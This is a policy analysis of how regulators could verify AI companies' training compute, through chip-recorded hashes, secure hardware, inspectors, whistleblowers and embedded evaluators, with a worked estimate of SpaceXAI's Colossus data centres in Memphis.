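No current American or European law bans large training runs, so a regulator couldn't reasonably slow down a company's whole fleet. It could instead let companies accept the limits in exchange for a smaller audit. If Google restricted the chips that serve its cloud customers, for instance, the auditor could spend more time on its other chips. But the restricted chips could still generate synthetic data or attempted solutions for reinforcement learning, so the company would have to report that work separately.

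### Making chips record their own work

Shavit's full scheme would detect undeclared runs using evidence stored on the chips. At random times, about once every ten days on each chip, built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. An inspector who later examined the chip could ask the company for a training transcript that accounted for the hash, and a company that had hidden the run would have no genuine transcript to provide.

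Because a large run uses thousands of chips, inspectors need to examine only a few. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, Shavit calculates that examining 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching, within a month of its end, any run of at least twice the threshold. The company could send the chips to a neutral site if it didn't want inspectors in its data centre.

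Other designs would have the chip sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and works better with confidential computing, which runs code in protected areas of the hardware. Several manufacturers already offer versions of both, and some cloud companies offer confidential computing. A limited form of workload certificate exists as open-source software.

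Current chips probably aren't secure enough to rely on when a company has a strong reason to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe researchers with small budgets breaking the security features of leading companies' products. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. Google designs its own TPUs, so it would again be vouching for its own hardware.

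A more ambitious approach, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor could record the chip's work, limit which other chips it communicates with, or stop it. The processor could also destroy the chip if someone opened the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years, though their general estimate is two to five years.

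Ansari cites a longer timetable for measuring operations on the chip itself. Development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. If manufacturers began now, they would reach that point in 2032 at the earliest. Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That seems the right standard for domestic regulation, since a broken seal would give officials a reason to investigate, and a company would find it hard to explain thousands of broken seals.

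### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors can do some of this work before the technology is ready. They can count chips, compare job logs with what is running and, if the law allows it, read the code. Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access can often make up for immature technology.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, if each examined 1,000 chips a year and the chips kept the records described above. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, which is about one and a half times the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. At 1,000 chips a year, one inspector could examine the 60 chips in the earlier example in about three weeks.

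Employees may know about work that inspectors don't think to look for. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. Many would know only a small part of the project, so a regulator could show them the relevant part of the company's declaration and ask whether it matched what they had seen. Those who speak up could be protected by requiring the company to send many employees to regular private meetings with the regulator, so that nobody stands out for attending.

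Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies. If the log shows that a cluster ranked advertisements in March, the engineers who kept it running should be able to describe that work. Baker and colleagues warn that a company could limit a secret project to a small and loyal group, and that fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Money and legal protection would make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, and pays them 10–30% of the fines their information leads to. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but mainly those whose job is to manage safety risks, so a technician who noticed an undeclared hall of chips might have to rely on general employment law. A compute reporting law should explicitly protect data-centre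 staff and contractors.

### Evaluators inside companies

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies by agreement. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

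In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

It is unclear whether either arrangement covers compute records. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see some of them, but that doesn't mean they have been asked to audit them. OpenAI's assessors could presumably check chip-hour logs only if their agreed scope included them. Either company might also regard a compute total as confidential and redact it.

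Unlike bank examiners, who work for the state and can legally demand records, evaluators rely on a voluntary arrangement that the company can end or decline to widen. An evaluator who had compared a training run's logs with the reported total could still provide much better evidence than the company's own statement. The two sides could agree in advance that the evaluator may publish one sentence on whether the total was accurate to within 30%, the tolerance in the EU's guidelines. Without that agreement, if a report didn't mention compute, outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found no problem or hadn't looked.

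Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so other companies already have some records of how those chips are used. An embedded auditor would be more useful at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, where no other company has such records.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies can reasonably object that a training transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Re-running the work in a trusted cluster addresses much of this concern, because the regulator needs to learn only whether the results match. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a related approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, using confidential computing to run private safety tests. Job logs are less sensitive than code, but they still reveal how a company divides its research, so a regulator should collect broad categories and ask for details only when the totals don't add up.

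Monitoring equipment could also give spies a way in. A gateway that reads decrypted traffic would be an obvious target, and so would a trusted cluster holding the weights of several companies' best models. Erasing each company's files after a test and letting both sides inspect the equipment beforehand can reduce the risk but not remove it. For domestic oversight, it would make sense to start with logs and power meters, which don't expose the weights, and to require a re-run only if there is a specific reason to doubt the records.

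The cost depends mostly on whether the method needs new chips. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% of their training costs much more readily than 20%. Re-running 60 short segments would cost less than that 1%, though storage and the trusted cluster would add to the total. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator that wanted chips to record their own work would almost certainly have to apply the rule only to new chips and wait for companies to retire the older ones.

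## A worked example: the Colossus data centres

xAI's two Colossus data centres in the Memphis area are probably the best-documented clusters that any AI company has built for its own models. Satellites have photographed them repeatedly, Elon Musk posts figures about them, and SpaceX described them to investors before listing its shares in 2026. Without a new disclosure law, outsiders are unlikely to learn more about an in-house cluster than they know about these two.

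### Owners, tenants and chips

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its AI division, SpaceXAI, now owns the chips at both sites. But according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic has used all of the first site's capacity since May 2026. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) lists four known users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic, the AI developer Reflection, and Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX agreed to buy earlier in the year.

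Under the largest lease, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both sites, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). Colossus 1 could therefore become an in-house cluster again within three months.

SpaceX seems to have rented out Colossus 1 partly because it was hard to use for training. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design couldn't be used*, this mix was inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, and Anthropic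 uses the site for inference. Colossus 2 has only Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the newer GB300.

SpaceX now provides Colossus 1's compute to Anthropic, so a regulator could compare SpaceX's bills with Anthropic's records. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's own use is harder to estimate because an analyst first has to subtract the tenants' share.

### Colossus in March 2025

xAI brought the first 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus. By March 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated, the cluster had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and had cost $7 billion in hardware, or $35,000 per chip. Its power per chip was:

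300 MW ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 kW

The H100 itself uses about 0.7 kilowatts of this, and the servers, network and cooling use the rest. Lockwood reports in *AI datacenters* that the site had approval for 150 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would power only 100,000 chips, so an analyst relying on the approval alone would have missed half the cluster.

The cluster had a peak speed of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about twice the threshold in the American draft rule. At 35% utilisation, it could have performed about 5.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than five times California's threshold of 10^26 and 54 times the EU's 10^25.

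The 35% utilisation is an assumption and may be too high. Baxtel, a website about data centres, cites a report in The Information that xAI's utilisation was about 11%, compared with roughly 40% at its competitors. At 11%, the same 90 days would yield 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is less than a third of the first estimate but still above California's threshold.

### From megawatts to training compute at Colossus 2

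Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to date the construction. In February 2025, workers were clearing land beside an existing building. By September there were 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and by October the first cluster seemed to be running. Epoch put the site's IT power at 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June 2026, and was still using the June figure in September 2026.

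To convert 946 megawatts into chips, an analyst needs the power per chip. SpaceX's prospectus gives 130 megawatts for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus and 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, or about 1.3 and 1.9 kilowatts each. These figures leave out cooling. Epoch's estimates add about 14% for other IT equipment, which brings them to 1.48 and 2.18 kilowatts:

if every chip were an H100: 946 MW ÷ 1.48 kW ≈ 640,000 chips

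if every chip were a GB200: 946 MW ÷ 2.18 kW ≈ 435,000 chips

A GB200 is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so the second result equals 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus 2 at 946 MW, if all H100s | Colossus 2 at 946 MW, if all GB200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 million |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 1.98 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
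| Training compute in 90 days at 35% (FLOP) | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Time to reach 10^26 | 17 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| Time to reach 10^25 | 40 hours | 13 hours | 7 hours |

The estimate changes by a factor of 1.7 depending on which chip is assumed, more than Epoch's usual error of a factor of 1.4 for power. In this case, the prospectus names the chips. Epoch's own figure of 1.112 million H100-equivalents is very close to the GB200 result, but the two aren't independent because both rely on the prospectus.

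Epoch also checked the June estimate of 946 megawatts of IT power against the equipment outside. The cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the generators about 900. These differences are well within the normal error, but the 96 megawatts between the cooling figure and the June estimate would power about 113,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the draft rule's threshold. The check could therefore confirm that Colossus 2 was very large, but it could have missed another cluster above that threshold.

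Colossus 2 has since grown to an estimated 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Winer, who cites Epoch AI's analysis of images taken on October 28, 2026. At 35% utilisation, it would perform about 4.0 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. When Epoch AI launched its map of data centres a year earlier, it forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026. That was an impressive forecast, but xAI had announced its plans openly, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a secretive company.

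### Comparing estimates for the whole company

SpaceXAI's known sites had about 50,000 fewer H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 than the 615,000 that Epoch estimates it was using. Colossus 1 had about 276,000, if all its GB200s had arrived by then, and Colossus 2 had 278,000. A smaller site in Atlanta, which appears in Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, had about 11,000, bringing the total to 565,000.

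Rented chips may explain the difference. SpaceX's prospectus lists higher cloud-computing costs among the reasons for its AI division's larger loss in early 2026, so the company was apparently still renting some compute. The difference is also small enough to be an estimation error.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its count of chip owners uses the data centres' operating capacity for Colossus instead of chip sales. A hidden SpaceXAI site would probably be missing from both the count and the map, and the two would still agree, so the count is not further confirmation.

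SpaceX's own reports are a better test. The company publishes a figure called "Nameplate Compute Draw", the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each needs, excluding cooling. On March 31, 2026, it was 1.0 gigawatt, 20% higher than Epoch's estimate of about 0.83 gigawatts for the two Memphis sites. By the end of June, SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), 9% higher than Epoch's total of 1.286 gigawatts. One likely reason for the gap is that SpaceX counts all installed chips, while Epoch tries to count only those that are operating.

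The prospectus also calls SpaceX the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". But the prospectus's figure of 1.0 gigawatt covers both sites, and the Bloomberg report suggests SpaceX had trouble making them work together. For a single training run in spring 2026, the 490 megawatts at Colossus 2 is a more realistic limit than the company's total.

### What the tenants leave for SpaceXAI

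The Memphis and Atlanta sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in summer 2026, two and a half times as many as at the end of 2025, but SpaceXAI had access to far fewer. Neither SpaceX nor its tenants have published a full breakdown of who uses the chips at Colossus 2, so analysts have to estimate it from the rents.

Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimates that Anthropic's $15 billion a year pays for all of Colossus 1 and about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2, at an average price of roughly $5 per chip-hour. The Colossus 2 estimate is very sensitive to that price. It would be nearly 200,000 chips at $4 and about 55,000 at $6.

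Reflection pays $150 million a month for GB300s, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs*. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent 41,000 chips. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, and at that price Reflection would get only 18,000. Epoch doesn't list Google as a user of Colossus 2, so the chips it rents may be somewhere else.

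Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in the summer. Subtracting Robonomics' estimate for Anthropic and either estimate for Reflection leaves 304,000 to 327,000 for SpaceXAI, including Cursor. If Google's chips were also at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have about 194,000 to 217,000. SpaceXAI was therefore using perhaps 500,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, fairly close to the 615,000 at the end of 2025, although it owned far more.

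That is enough for 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation. Even in a pessimistic case, where Anthropic has nearly 200,000 chips, Reflection has 41,000, Google's 110,000 are on the site and utilisation is 11%, SpaceXAI could still perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. An outsider can be fairly confident that the company could exceed California's threshold, but the margin could be anywhere from about twofold to twentyfold.

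It is harder still to say what SpaceXAI did with those chips. The prospectus states that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 in May 2026. Suppose training began when the first cluster opened in October 2025 and used every chip on the site until SpaceX filed the prospectus on May 20. At 35% utilisation, the run could have reached:

1.4 × 10^27 (October to early April) + 0.7 × 10^27 (early April to May 20) ≈ 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP

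The real figure could easily be a tenth of this, since SpaceXAI also needed compute to run experiments and serve users. The European Commission should receive an estimate if SpaceX offers Grok 5 in Europe, but California's law doesn't require one.

### What each source established, and when

| Source | What it established | Delay | What it left unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements | Expansion plans, tenants, rough chip counts | None; often ahead of the event | Whether the figures were right |
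| Permits and power approvals | 150 MW at Colossus; more than 100 MW of grid power at Colossus 2 | Usually ahead of the power's use | Total power, number of chips |
| Satellite and drone images | Construction dates, cooling, turbines | About a month for the latest estimate | Chip types, users |
| Chip estimates | 615,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 | Nine months | How the company divided them |
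| Legal filings | Chip types, power per cluster, rents, where Grok 5 was training | Six weeks to 20 months | Utilisation, size of any run |

None of these sources shows how SpaceXAI divides its chips between training and inference, how many operations it used to train each model, or whether it has models it uses only internally. The prospectus came closest, but SpaceX published it because it wanted to sell shares, and a private company with the same machines wouldn't have had to publish one.

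The delays matter because clusters this large can do a lot of computation in a month. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked it second, behind Amazon's Indiana campus. Epoch published the higher estimate on November 27, 30 days after the images. In those 30 days, the additional chips alone could have performed about 3.3 × 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation.

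Public statements come out sooner, but they need checking. On December 6, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would roughly double its 1,246 megawatts within about 30 days. A week earlier, he had claimed that a new grid connection would supply almost another gigawatt. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that would supply the power, hadn't stated an amount or a date, and its last documented approval was for just over 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

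The two claims also aren't quite consistent. With cooling, the site needed about 1,680 megawatts in October, or 1.35 watts for every watt of IT power. An extra gigawatt would support about 740 megawatts of IT power, but doubling the site would take 1,246 megawatts. SpaceX would need to get the rest of the power elsewhere, perhaps from more gas turbines. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, describes dozens of temporary turbines already powering the expansion, and disputes over their permits and pollution. These disputes help analysts because a contested permit draws more public attention to a site's power supply than a routine one does.

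### A company with many smaller sites

Colossus is an unusually easy case. The two Memphis sites hold about 99% of SpaceXAI's known compute, and the chips come from Nvidia, which publishes their speeds.

If another company spread the same 1.4 million H100-equivalents over 50-megawatt sites, it would need 33 sites with about 42,000 each, assuming the density Epoch estimates for Google's data centre in Omaha (about 840 per megawatt). Epoch's map generally includes only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts, so all 33 could be missing from it. Each site's computing speed would also be less than half the draft rule's threshold. But each could perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation, enough to exceed California's threshold.

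Chips that a company designs for itself would add more uncertainty. If an analyst knew that a Google site had 946 megawatts but not which TPUs it used, Epoch's 2026 and 2028 figures for Omaha would give a range of 0.8 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for Colossus 2.

SpaceX is becoming more like Google in this respect. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counts 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several SpaceX sites. The company also plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, and to begin putting AI computers into orbit as early as 2028. Researchers could not track computers in orbit through photographs of cooling towers or neighbours' challenges to permits.
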